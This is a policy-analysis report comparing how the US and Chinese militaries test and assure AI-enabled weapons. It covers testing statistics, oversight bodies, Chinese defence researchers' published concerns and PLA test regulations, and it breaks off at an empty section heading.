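# How the Chinese and US militaries assure their AI systems: a comparison

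## What does assurance mean for a military AI system, and who provides it?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift sensor data, schedule repairs, steer uncrewed vehicles and pick out possible targets. Assurance is the work of building justified confidence that such a system will do what it should, and nothing it should not, under the conditions of war. Engineers and officials build that confidence through tests, analysis of the design and monitoring once the system is in service.

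The United States and China are both trying to field military AI quickly. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), use the word intelligentization (智能化) for the stage of modernisation based on AI and autonomy. *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes a Chinese goal, set in 2020, of speeding up that stage by 2027 alongside the two older ones, mechanisation and networking. The US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, must field AI faster than it ever has to stay competitive, according to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at the department's AI office and two research centres. It is less clear whether each side wants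 to be confident that a weapon will work in combat or that it will not do unacceptable harm.

Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as having good enough reason to believe that a system will do its job without creating "unacceptable risks", from design to disposal, provided that its users keep to the scope set for it. The scope matters because confidence gained from testing a system over a desert range does not carry over to using it in a city. Assurance usually produces an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence backs each claim. The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) summed up the idea in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) as "Arguments + Evidence = Justified Confidence".

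Assurance differs from trust because it must be justified. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) treats trust as a user's attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the system, so a crew can trust a bad system or distrust a good one. The paper takes its definition of trustworthiness from a US standards agency. It is a computer-security definition, concerned with the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and a weapon could arguably meet it while hitting the wrong vehicles. The Chinese term, trustworthy AI (可信人工智能), is broader and covers AI that is reliable, explainable, secure and controllable enough for people to rely on.

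### Verification, validation and the two kinds of testing

The rest of the definitions use the same example, a small armed drone with a camera and a target recogniser. The recogniser is software that marks some objects in the picture as enemy rocket launchers. A remote crew looks at the marks and decides whether to strike.

Verification means checking whether the product matches its specification. If the contract calls for a recogniser that finds 95% of the launchers in an agreed set of images and runs fast enough on the drone's own processor, verification means checking those two requirements. Validation means checking whether a product that meets the specification suits its purpose. The recogniser could pass verification and fail validation if, for instance, the contract described launchers in the open but the enemy parks them under netting.

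Both words also have narrower uses. The glossary in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) applies them to simulations and datasets, where validation means checking that the data suit the intended use and environment. Machine-learning engineers use "validation data" to mean the images they use to tune a model during development, so good results on those images do not show that the drone is fit for war.

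Developmental testing is done during design, by or for the developer, to find faults and check that the system meets its specifications. Operational testing puts the system in the hands of typical users under realistic conditions to determine whether it is effective and suitable. For the drone, the developmental test might be engineers flying over parked vehicles on a clear day. The operational test would be an ordinary artillery unit, short of sleep, using the drone at night while someone jams the radio link. The US Department of Defense sets out its rules for operational tests of AI in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The PLA approves equipment for service through its own formal system, called test and appraisal (试验鉴定).

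CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautioned that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. For example, an image recogniser that scores very well on still images could slow a unit down if the crew has to spend its time dismissing false detections.

### Why a learned system strains ordinary testing

Older military AI followed rules that programmers wrote by hand, and the Department of Defense guidebook treats it as ordinary software with the usual difficulties. Machine learning introduces new ones. Developers feed many examples to a training process, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs are mostly right. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of these numbers, most with no clear meaning.

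The drone's testers therefore lack a full specification. An engineer can write down exactly when an altitude alarm should sound, but nobody can describe, pixel by pixel, what a rocket launcher looks like from every angle in every light, which is why the developers used machine learning. Instead of a rule, the testers have labelled pictures, which cover only what someone thought to photograph.

The images a model receives in war differ from those it was trained on. If the training images came from summer exercises on dry ground, then snow, smoke, a new paint scheme or a replacement camera lens all change the input, and performance may fall without any part breaking. This gap between the training data and the data a model receives in use is called distribution shift.

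The failures are also hard to predict and hard to explain. Test engineers normally rely on a performance envelope, the limits within which a machine behaves smoothly, so they can infer something about its performance between two tested points. They usually know beforehand where behaviour will change abruptly, as the Department of Defense guidebook illustrates with aircraft near the speed of sound and voice links as delay approaches 200 milliseconds. For most machine learning, no theory identifies where such changes will occur, and they may be scattered throughout the range of conditions instead of at its edges. A recogniser that works at 500 metres and at 700 may fail at 600. Standard test designs interpolate between points, so they tend to overestimate how predictable the system is. Failures are hard to explain because engineers often cannot attribute them to a faulty line of code.

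The system also changes over time. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from its developmental-test office, describes continuous evolution as "making fixed configurations for testing a thing of the past". If developers retrain the drone's recogniser to cope with snow, the new version may do worse at dusk, and the old test results won't show this because they came from the previous model.

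Unlike bad weather, an opponent with decoys and a few captured drones will adapt, looking for the conditions in which the recogniser is weakest. Kapusta and colleagues list small manipulations of an image, corrupted training data and deliberately deceptive inputs among the threats to military AI.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Some simple arithmetic shows how much testing a modest claim requires. Let p be the chance that the recogniser fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, so the clean run must be long enough that a recogniser with a 1% failure rate would manage it at most one time in twenty:

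0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That makes 299 trials without a failure. For a failure rate below 0.1%, the same formula, ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, gives 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed without a failure is about three divided by the failure rate.

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest trials. If the tester allows one failure, showing a rate below 1% takes 473 trials instead of 299. Even a system that meets the requirement often fails the 299-trial test. A recogniser with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of roughly one failure in 2,800. Missed launchers and false marks also need separate counts, since only a trial with a launcher present can produce a miss.

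What counts as a trial matters as much as the number of trials. At 30 frames a second, 299 consecutive video frames of one truck cover about ten seconds. They are close to one trial repeated, so they provide almost no evidence of how well the system performs.

The Department of Defense guidebook cautions that errors in machine-learning outputs do not follow the traditional statistical models of failure rates. This probably affects the calculation less than it first appears to, because the formula works even when failures are irregular or unexplained. It does need independent trials of an unchanged system, drawn from the same conditions as the intended use, and military testers can rarely meet that last requirement. Suppose a recogniser fails whenever there is snow on the ground and never otherwise. If the test site has snow on one trial in 200, the failure rate is 0.5% and the recogniser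 has the same 22% chance of a clean run, but it would fail every time in a winter campaign fought in snow.

More trials at the same site would eventually expose the snow problem, but not a problem that never occurs there. The guidebook therefore calls for measuring average and worst-case performance separately, with testers searching for inputs that make the model fail.

### Combat reliability and safety

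Combat reliability means that a system performs its mission when needed, including under enemy interference. Safety means that it avoids unacceptable harm to its own forces, civilians or strategic stability, even when this reduces its performance.

The drone's threshold setting shows how they conflict. The recogniser scores each object, and the crew sees a mark only on objects that score above the threshold. Suppose a test area holds 100 launchers and 900 civilian lorries. At a low threshold the recogniser marks 95 launchers and 18 lorries. At a high threshold it marks 80 launchers and 2 lorries. A commander under rocket fire has reason to prefer the low threshold, while the lorry drivers would prefer the high one. Testing can supply these four numbers, but choosing a threshold requires a judgement about how to weigh the commander's losses against civilian losses.

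Official texts seldom announce that choice, and words such as "safe", "reliable" and "trustworthy" do not settle it. Four checks help to tell which idea a text is really about:

- Which failures count? A text about reliability counts missed targets, breakdowns and successful jamming. A text about safety also counts strikes that worked perfectly on the wrong object.
- Who is protected? It may be the crew, the equipment, friendly units, civilians, or both countries in a crisis that neither wants to escalate.
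- Who may stop the system? The answer could be the operator, a senior commander, a political authority or an automatic monitor, and it matters whether they may do so to prevent harm or only to keep command.
- What gives way when speed or performance conflicts with caution? The text may delay fielding, narrow the permitted use, or accept the risk.

American documents differ on who and what should be protected from harm. The Department of Defense manual illustrates "system safety" with accidents, mistakes or misuse that could harm "users, equipment, or other systems". This list does not mention civilians, although the department's separate directive on autonomous weapons requires designs to account for risk to non-targets. Kapusta and colleagues define harm more broadly, as undesirable impact on individuals, property, the environment, society or mission outcomes. Under that definition, missing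 a launcher and killing a lorry driver are both harms, so a promise to reduce "risk" does not specify which of them the programme will spend money to prevent.

The check on what a military gives up when its priorities conflict is probably the most informative of the four, because adding civilians to a list of concerns is easier than holding back a weapon that commanders want.

The aims of reliability and safety sometimes coincide, and those cases are poor evidence of a military's motives. The clearest example is friendly fire. If the recogniser marks a launcher belonging to its own side and the crew strikes it, the army loses a weapon it needed and kills its own soldiers, which is a failure of both reliability and safety. An army that cared only about winning would still try to prevent this, and to stop an enemy from hijacking the drone. Better evidence comes from cases where caution puts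 the military at some disadvantage and benefits outsiders, like the lorry drivers, or where a successful strike on a real target could widen a war.

### Who does the work

In both countries, several bodies share the work of assurance. Most of the Chinese ones answer to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party organ that commands the PLA. The exceptions are the state defence firms, which belong to the central government.

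| Side | Body | Main part in assurance |
|---|---|---|
| US | Office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, with its developmental-test office | Guidance on developmental testing; review of test plans for major programmes |
| US | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Rules for operational testing; independent oversight of listed programmes |
| US | Chief Digital and AI Office (renamed the Super Intelligence Office in 2026) | AI assurance methods; responsible-AI policy and tools |
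| US | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | Research on new assurance methods |
| US | Army, Navy and Air Force | Purchase of systems; tests by each service's own test organisations |
| China | Equipment Development Department, Central Military Commission | Management of equipment development and of test and appraisal |
| China | Science and Technology Commission, Central Military Commission | Direction of advanced defence research |
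| China | Academy of Military Sciences | Research on doctrine and military technology |
| China | National University of Defense Technology | Engineering research; training of technical officers |
| China | State defence firms | Design, production and developers' own tests |

Dividing the work between teams can leave some risks unchecked. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that tests a robot's software for familiar weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both are satisfied, but neither has checked whether a printed patch in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously.

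The balance between these bodies has shifted in the United States. The deputy secretary placed the AI office under the research and engineering chief in August 2025, according to CDAO (2025). The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* groups that office with DARPA and others under the same official, to get technology to troops more urgently. So the people who write the AI assurance guidance, the developmental-test office and the main research agency are now all under an official whose job is to speed up delivery. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation remains outside that structure but has fewer staff than before.

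In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the operational test office to cut civilian staff and drop any function that was redundant or not required by law, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional audit agency. The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), and GAO concluded that the cut limits how widely and deeply the office can oversee weapons. In February 2026 the office's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track purchasing route (Scanlon, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). By the same month, the office that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles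 to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). Fewer independent people are therefore in a position to notice a poor test, though none of this proves that any particular system had one.

No comparable account of staffing or audits exists for the Chinese bodies, and this difference in sources limits every comparison between the two countries. The United States publishes binding manuals, guidebooks, budgets and critical audits. Knowledge of the Chinese side comes mostly from journal articles, the military press and procurement notices, which more often cover researchers' concerns and what units want to buy than what testers must do. Stokes called China's military uses of AI "still shrouded in secrecy" and found little open information on fielded systems. He cites a study of 343 PLA equipment contracts that sorted the AI work into seven areas, including automated target recognition. Testing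 is not one of the seven, but that may reflect the study's choice of categories, or the PLA may pay for testing by other routes. The lack of any mention of a practice in Chinese sources is therefore weak evidence that the practice is absent. The United States has also become less open. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the operational test office had taken all its public reports off its website. The renamed AI office no longer lists most of its senior posts, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). American manuals record what testers are supposed to do, but they don't show whether testers did it. The open record is good enough to compare stated priorities and known concerns, but not to rank the two militaries by how well their systems have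 done in tests.

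## What do Chinese defence researchers say is wrong with their AI?

Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), spent about six months reading what Chinese defence experts write for each other. He had kept hearing that China was catching up with the United States in military AI or pulling ahead, and that it cared less about the risks and would cut corners on testing to get there. He turned to the experts' writing because nobody he asked could support the second claim with an official Chinese document or authoritative scholarship, he recalled in *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024), a podcast interview.

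For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick searched a large database of Chinese papers from 2020 to 2022 for pairs of keywords in titles and abstracts. He found about 250 papers, read the 130 that were really about military AI, and logged in detail the 59 that discussed barriers to developing or fielding it. PLA officers and staff of PLA universities wrote 20 of the 59, defence industry researchers wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 give no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies.

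Most of these researchers are enthusiastic about military AI. They expect it to speed up decisions and make strikes more precise, and they see a chance to overtake the United States. But most think China is behind for now. Xue Ying and Fang Chao, of a high-technology laboratory at Tsinghua University, wrote in 2021 that China's military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other powers.

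Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a Chinese author's career, Bresnick treated recommendations as evidence of shortcomings, which affects much of what he reports. If an author calls for test standards for drone swarms, for example, Bresnick infers that the PLA lacks good ones. This is a sensible way to read cautious writers, but researchers everywhere call for more research, so the method probably picks up some problems that are only gaps in the literature.

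### Complaints about the technology

Bresnick sorts the complaints about trustworthiness under six headings and gives 20 examples:

- Explainability, meaning whether people can tell why a system produced an output, has eight examples. Ning Liyue and Hu Shiyou, who study missile seekers under jamming, write that machine learning explains itself poorly. Wang Canghong and Hu Caishuang worry that people will not trust recommendations they cannot follow.
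- Predictability has four. Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang, in an article on arms control for autonomous weapons, blame the neural networks and other techniques on which such weapons depend.
- Reliability has three, including a warning by Sun Haiyong that unreliable AI weapons could make war between great powers more likely.
- Robustness has two. Zeng Zilin writes that an enemy can deceive networks trained on specific datasets with adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to cause errors.
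- Controllability also has two. Du Jin and Zhang Guyue, both writing on law, doubt that people can keep complete control of AI systems.
- Bias has one, a concern about image recognition from Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing.

Bresnick does not count how many of the 59 articles raise each complaint, so the eight examples of concern about explainability suggest that it is common but don't show how common.

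The translation is also uncertain, because the Chinese word 安全 can mean either safety or security and Bresnick had to choose between them from context. An author who complains that a weapon is not 安全 may mean that it could kill the wrong people, which is a safety concern, or that an enemy could break into it, which is mostly a concern about combat reliability.

### Complaints about data, standards and testing

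Researchers are more specific about the PLA's own practices. Qian Guixin and Sheng Da, of the Dalian Naval Academy, studied the use of AI in naval gunnery and found that the navy records some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. This introduces errors and prevents other units from training systems on the data. Li Bo-xia and three co-authors point out that China has little combat data because it has not fought a war in over four decades. Exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, so a system trained on them may behave differently in battle, a problem known as distribution shift. Even data from a real battle would be hard to label, given the general confusion and the enemy's attempts to deceive the sensors.

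A shortage of combat data hurts testing at least as much as training. Algorithms can sometimes learn from a few examples, but testers still need just as many realistic trials to evaluate them.

Xu Chenhua writes that the standardisation of intelligent weapons is still at an early stage, and proposes a framework to cover algorithms, data, networks and testing. Guo Yong-jin and Ju Hong-bin complain that developers of uncrewed naval systems work in "scattered and chaotic conditions". Ning and Hu want standard datasets for testing AI in missiles. Without them, if two factories each report 95% accuracy on their own pictures, a buyer cannot tell which seeker is better, or whether either is any good.

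Niu and Wang say that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario, and that the tests may be dangerous. Xue and Fang add that testers have no good way to measure how intelligent a system is, which makes people reluctant to trust it. Others complain about cost. Wang Canghong and Hu want everyone from the device manufacturer to the end user to test their own part before anyone links the parts, since a drone that works alone may still fail in a swarm.

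Bresnick concludes that weak standards and testing are among the most serious obstacles to the way the PLA hopes to fight. His evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. His notes on testing cite 12 articles, but only five of them for actual problems. He cites the other seven for the importance of testing or for recommendations on how to do it. He acknowledges that the researchers spend more effort on proposing test regimes than on analysing existing ones. The articles barely cover how the PLA's formal test system works.

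Bresnick considers trustworthiness, network security and battlefield communications to be problems for both militaries. He thinks that data, sensors, standards and testing may trouble the PLA more, though he made no systematic comparison. The complaints about testing, however, apply to both militaries, because neither can test every scenario, and the American guidebook for developmental testers describes the same problem. An organisation can fix a lack of shared datasets and standards, but Bresnick's impression was that China had only begun to do so.

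### The harms they expect

The researchers name four kinds of harm: unwanted war or escalation, civilian deaths, attacks on friendly forces, and poorer performance in combat. They argue some of these much more fully than others.

The researchers pay most attention to the risk of war, including the risk that people will act on a machine's mistake. Chen, Ge and Song fear that biased intelligence tools will produce misjudgements and false alarms. Han Hongtao, writing on nuclear forces, objects to using AI in early warning or nuclear command because its outputs are hard to explain. An officer who cannot see why the system reports a missile launch has little basis for overruling it. Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, who have PLA affiliations, add that people may rely too much on such systems and escalate unintentionally.

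The danger can also come from AI's speed, even if nothing malfunctions. A contributor to the PLA's newspaper, 解放军报 (2020), known in English as *PLA Daily*, argued in May 2020 that when AI speeds up one side's decisions, the other side has less time to respond, which gives each side more reason to strike first. The same writer explains that armies would field AI whose robustness they cannot guarantee because no great power dares to fall behind. They are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is safest for itself and all end up worse off. This is similar to the corner-cutting Bresnick had heard Americans predict of China, but the writer expects it of any great power.

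Most of the authors Bresnick cites expect emerging technologies to harm stability. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, civilian academics in Beijing whom Bresnick also cites, disagree. In their article on AI and the changing form of war, *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (贾 and 王, 2020), they argued that AI strengthens the conventional deterrence of great powers and leaves nuclear stability intact.

Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting argue that AI cannot make value judgements or distinguish combatants from non-combatants, because it only calculates. Chen Weijun and two colleagues, who work on air-to-surface weapons, treat a related difficulty as an engineering problem, saying that sensors struggle to tell warships from civilian ships in crowded waters. Safety and combat reliability coincide here too, because a missile that hits a civilian ship is wasted.

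Bresnick lists attacks on friendly forces among his findings but does not link them to a particular article. The argument about combat performance is that systems which cope badly with new conditions will fail in war, and that soldiers who distrust a system will use it badly or leave it switched off.

Some of these authors care about safety as well as combat reliability, but there is much less sign that they would give anything up for safety. Bresnick finds that they favour developing the weapons despite their worries. He cites Du for saying that the deployment of military AI needs restrictions, and Ma Zhixuan for explicitly urging caution in applying it, in an article about how the US military finds and strikes targets.

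### Have the concerns changed since 2022?

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) covers a later period, from January 2024 to July 2025. Four researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers with PLA links, together with public statements by senior officers. Most of this material concerns ways to find and strike targets faster, and a much smaller share concerns logistics, but the study also collects the doubts it contains about AI.

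| Concern | 2020–2022, from Bresnick | 2024–2025, from Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | No recent combat data; paper records; poor sharing between units | Still scarce, especially under water and for complex air combat; more work on synthetic data and small samples |
| Standards and testing | Few shared standards or test datasets; high costs | No separate heading; proposals for common measurement rules and a platform for sharing test data |
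| Security | Contaminated training data; tampering with algorithms | Hidden backdoors in models; attacks on computing centres and power plants |
| Users | May distrust the system or rely on it too much | Need more training; may see only what the AI shows them |
| War and escalation | Most cited authors expect harm to stability | Little attention |

Concerns about data and security appear in both periods. The newer concern is how commanders use AI. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argues that AI cannot take responsibility for actions, so users must ask it the right questions, know its limits and settle in advance who is accountable. Other writers warn of "information cocoons", in which commanders come to look only at what the system presents. Some fear that AI will make mistakes so unlike human ones that nobody will think to check for them. The spread of language models, which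 tend to invent facts, probably explains part of this shift.

Wang and colleagues found little attention to escalation, AI acting beyond human control, or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Escalation seems to have disappeared as a topic, which would matter more if the disappearance were real. Wang and colleagues suggest that PLA researchers may not be interested or may not appreciate the risks, that these subjects may be confined to classified journals, or that the PLA may leave them to civilians.

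The two studies also drew on different kinds of sources. Six of Bresnick's seven keyword pairs combined AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, so his search was almost certain to find authors who worry about nuclear war. Most of the 16 journals in the RAND study are technical, with titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*. None is a foreign-policy journal like those that published several of the articles on escalation in Bresnick's sample. Comparing the two samples therefore cannot show that Chinese concern about escalation fell.

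The concern seems to have continued outside those technical journals. 贾 and 王 (2025), in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响*, on generative AI and international security, argue that AI-written propaganda deepens hostility between states and raises the risk of conflict. Five years earlier, the same two academics had found AI harmless to nuclear stability, though they were discussing a different use of it. According to 肖, 孙 and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a Tsinghua University centre and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019. This fits the idea that civilians handle the subject.

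When military writers do raise it, they tend to blame the United States. The RAND researchers quote a *PLA Daily* article in which Shi Haiming and two co-authors warn that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. In March 2026, the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned against letting algorithms decide who lives or dies, according to a transcript published by 腾讯新闻, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. He was answering a question about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran.

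The RAND review has no heading for explainability either, yet engineers were still working on it in late 2025. In *面向智能空战的有人/无人机协同可解释方法*, 熊, 张 and colleagues (2025) study crewed and uncrewed aircraft that fight as a team. They regard deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns tactics from rewards over many trial runs, as the key technology for such teams, but also call it a "black box" whose tactics are hard to understand and trust. Their method first uses a probabilistic model of the mission to identify the moments on a flight path when the drone made an important decision. It then divides the credit for each decision among the drone's inputs using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages what each input contributes over every order in which the inputs could be added.

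For example, suppose the drone's inclination to attack is 10% with no information, 40% with only the distance to the enemy, 20% with only the angle, and 80% with both. Distance adds 30 points if it is added first and 60 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 45 points. The angle adds 10 or 40, so its share is 25. The two shares add up to the full rise of 70 points.

The pilot now knows that distance mattered most, but not whether attacking was a good idea. 熊, 张 and their colleagues say they want to help pilots understand why the drone makes its decisions, and report that they made the model easier to explain without reducing its performance. These explanations may increase a pilot's trust in the system more than they increase its trustworthiness. A plausible explanation for a bad decision could even make the pilot less likely to stop it.

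Chinese assessments of overall progress have stayed modest too. In *国防支出首提“智能化”,专家解读:新域新质作战力量是重点*, 郭 (2026) quotes the military commentator Zhang Junshe as saying that the PLA has largely completed mechanisation but has only just started on intelligentization. Xue and Fang had said much the same nearly five years earlier. However, Zhang was explaining why the new defence budget named intelligentization as a priority for the first time, and saying that the PLA has only just started helps justify more spending.

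### What journal articles can show about the PLA

Many of these authors work outside the PLA and have probably never seen its best systems. Those inside may not know about the latest work, and probably couldn't publish it if they did. Bresnick acknowledges this and says he is reporting perceptions, which may not match reality. In Taiwan, 翟 and 謝 (2024) independently judged in *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰* that China could not soon reverse its lag behind the United States in military AI. Their judgement supports the general claim that the PLA is behind, but not any particular complaint about testing.

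Censorship is a harder problem. In the interview with McBrien and colleagues, Bresnick says the state appears to control academics in these journals less than the mass media because they are writing for one another, but he accepts that nobody outside can know how much they leave out. Censorship probably suppresses some kinds of complaint more than others. An engineer who says that the PLA needs more data is fairly safe, because that is a request for resources, but an officer who says that a weapon already in service might kill civilians is accusing someone. Besides understating the trouble, censorship could therefore make Chinese writing look more concerned with combat reliability, and less with safety, than Chinese experts are.

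Chinese authors may also describe American problems when they mean their own. Five of the 20 examples in Bresnick's list of trustworthiness complaints come from Zeng's article, more than from any other, and that article is about how the US Army is adopting AI. Three of the 18 articles behind the list have titles about American programmes, and one of those also covers Russian programmes. Zeng may be criticising the PLA indirectly, or may be repeating what Americans say about themselves. One reviewer of Bresnick's study suspected that a passage on cyberattacks leading to war was repeated from American sources, since the idea is more common in American writing than in Chinese. If Chinese authors often repeat American views, some of the resemblance between Chinese and American concerns comes from their reading of Pentagon documents, and is weak evidence that the two militaries reached the same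 concerns separately. The complaints about paper gunnery records and unrealistic exercises are better evidence, since nobody would have copied them from an American report.

Some authors also have something to gain. Guo Yuansheng, vice-chairman of an industry alliance for sensor makers, writes that Chinese sensors are well below the best foreign ones, then asks for an industrial policy to fund the companies that make them. He may be right about the sensors, but his position is a reason to discount the claim a little. Bresnick thinks deliberate misrepresentation is unlikely because the audience is other Chinese defence experts, who could spot it.

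The RAND study also has weaknesses. The researchers found their journals by following leads from one to the next, and could often read only abstracts. They had no good way to tell which articles mattered, because the articles were too new for citation counts to mean much. They argue that the research matches the PLA's publicly stated goals, and they checked it against news of actual equipment and exercises. These checks are better at confirming the PLA's ambitions than Chinese researchers' doubts about AI, because the PLA shows its drone swarms on television but has no reason to publicise a failed test.

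An earlier CSET study argued that high-level plans are poor guides to what a military does in practice, and that critics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk". Articles by officers and engineers are also worth reading because people writing for colleagues have less reason to posture. But neither Bresnick nor the RAND researchers can show that anyone in command reads these articles, and Bresnick makes no claim about the writers' influence. His evidence shows that some people in the Chinese system worry about unreliable AI, but China could still cut corners on testing, because commanders could know of all these worries and field the weapons anyway.

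## How does the PLA test new equipment, and does AI fit?

In principle, a new weapon must pass through the PLA's formal system of test and appraisal before ordinary units receive it. In February 2022, Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, signed the regulation that governs this system. According to CGTN's three-sentence notice, *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022), the regulation has 56 articles in 11 chapters, covers the basic tasks, contents and management of equipment testing, and serves as the "fundamental rule" for the work.

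The regulation's changes are harder to establish because the notice doesn't compare it with earlier rules. Grevatt (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, reported that the regulation aims to make China's home-grown military technology more capable. The EurAsian Times, citing Xinhua and the *South China Morning Post*, said that what was probably the same regulation raised performance and quality criteria and required all new weapons to cope with AI-driven warfare. The last requirement applies to weapons in general and is not a procedure for testing AI. For example, a radar with no AI could meet it by tracking drone swarms.

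The PLA's emphasis on realistic testing predates the regulation. In an interview on the PLA's news site, 81.cn (2019), Wang Changqin said that since 2012 the military had introduced lifelong accountability for quality and worked on a test and appraisal system to ensure that equipment suits real combat.

### Three stages, and where a learned system strains them

The official English notice neither lists the test stages nor names the bodies that run them. Chinese engineers generally describe three:

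- Performance testing (性能试验) checks equipment against its technical specification. For the small armed drone with a target recogniser, that means how far it flies and how many launchers it finds in agreed conditions. The developer does the early part, and military test bases do the part that counts towards approval.
- Operational testing (作战试验) puts the drone in the hands of troops, who use it on realistic missions alongside other equipment. The armed service that will own the drone organises this stage, and a decision on whether to bring it into service follows.
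- In-service assessment (在役考核) continues in ordinary units, which report on faults, upkeep and how well the drone suits the way they fight.

The order of the stages is better established than this division of labour, which may vary with the equipment.

A learned recogniser is difficult to test at every stage. Performance testing needs a full specification, which the recogniser does not have. Operational testing can expose problems with netting, jamming and tired crews, but it provides few trials because it includes only a few missions. In-service assessment looks the most suitable, because only this stage lasts long enough to catch a model that gets worse as conditions change. If the developer then retrains the recogniser, someone must decide whether the new version goes back to performance testing. No public Chinese rule specifies how large a change would require that.

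Operational testing can go wrong even for ordinary equipment. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2025) write in *基于UAF的装备作战试验指标体系构建方法* that badly chosen indicators have turned some operational tests into performance tests in extreme environments. For example, flying a reconnaissance drone at 30 degrees below zero shows that its battery copes with cold, but not that an artillery unit would find enemy launchers in time to hit them. They propose breaking the mission into small "meta-tasks" and deriving the measurements from those, and they demonstrate the method on a reconnaissance drone. They submitted the paper in April 2023, so the problem apparently persisted more than a year after the 2022 regulation.

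Approving a design is different from accepting the copies that a factory delivers. The PLA's standard for acceptance is GJB 3677B-2023, one of China's national military standards (国家军用标准, GJB), which sets out how military representatives inspect equipment that the PLA has ordered or had repaired. The documents it cites cover batch control, inspection, statistics and contract supervision, and none is about AI. Inspecting more shells or engines from a batch is useful because each may have its own flaw. But every drone in a batch carries the same image-recognition model, so inspecting 20 drones instead of one reveals more about the cameras and motors and almost nothing more about whether the model confuses lorries with launchers.

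Revised regulations on equipment research, in force since March 2025, also cover quality control, acceptance, safety and confidentiality, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025). They call for high quality, efficiency and low costs. No GJB (national military standard) specifically for testing AI-enabled equipment is publicly known, nor is any official test result for a PLA AI system.

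### What researchers propose

Researchers have published many proposals. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) reviewed work on evaluating drone swarms and found unclear indicators, vague standards and outdated methods. Other Chinese authors had made similar complaints about standards in general. Swarms are hard to evaluate because their behaviour comes from the interaction between drones.

Grading is a popular approach. Shen, Wu and colleagues propose levels of swarm intelligence in *基于群体 OODA 的无人集群系统智能评价模型及方法*. They base the levels on a collective version of the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that military planners use to describe combat decisions. Two of them later used machine learning to evaluate a swarm's robustness when its members share what they sense, in *Intelligent evaluation of robustness of unmanned swarms in cooperative sensing scenario* (2025).

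Others want to move much of the testing into simulation. In *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare*, Zhong, Zhang and Wu (2024) of PLA Unit 63966 build digital models of a piece of equipment, the terrain and the environment, and use a cycle of modelling, testing and verification to make the models more credible. They report that this is quicker and cheaper than testing real equipment. In *Intelligent Assessment Method for MAV/UAV Collaborative Combat Effectiveness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Air Force Engineering University simulate attacks on surface targets by crewed and uncrewed aircraft, then train a neural network on the results to score new plans quickly.

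Simulation could supply the hundreds or thousands of trials that a live range cannot. But if a simulator models snow unrealistically, even 10,000 simulated flights over it will repeat the same error, and a neural network trained on those flights will learn it. Checking simulations against real trials therefore matters more than the savings from simulating. Public sources give little detail about how the PLA divides testing between simulators and live ranges, or about any ranges dedicated to AI.

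### A scoring scheme for swarms, worked through

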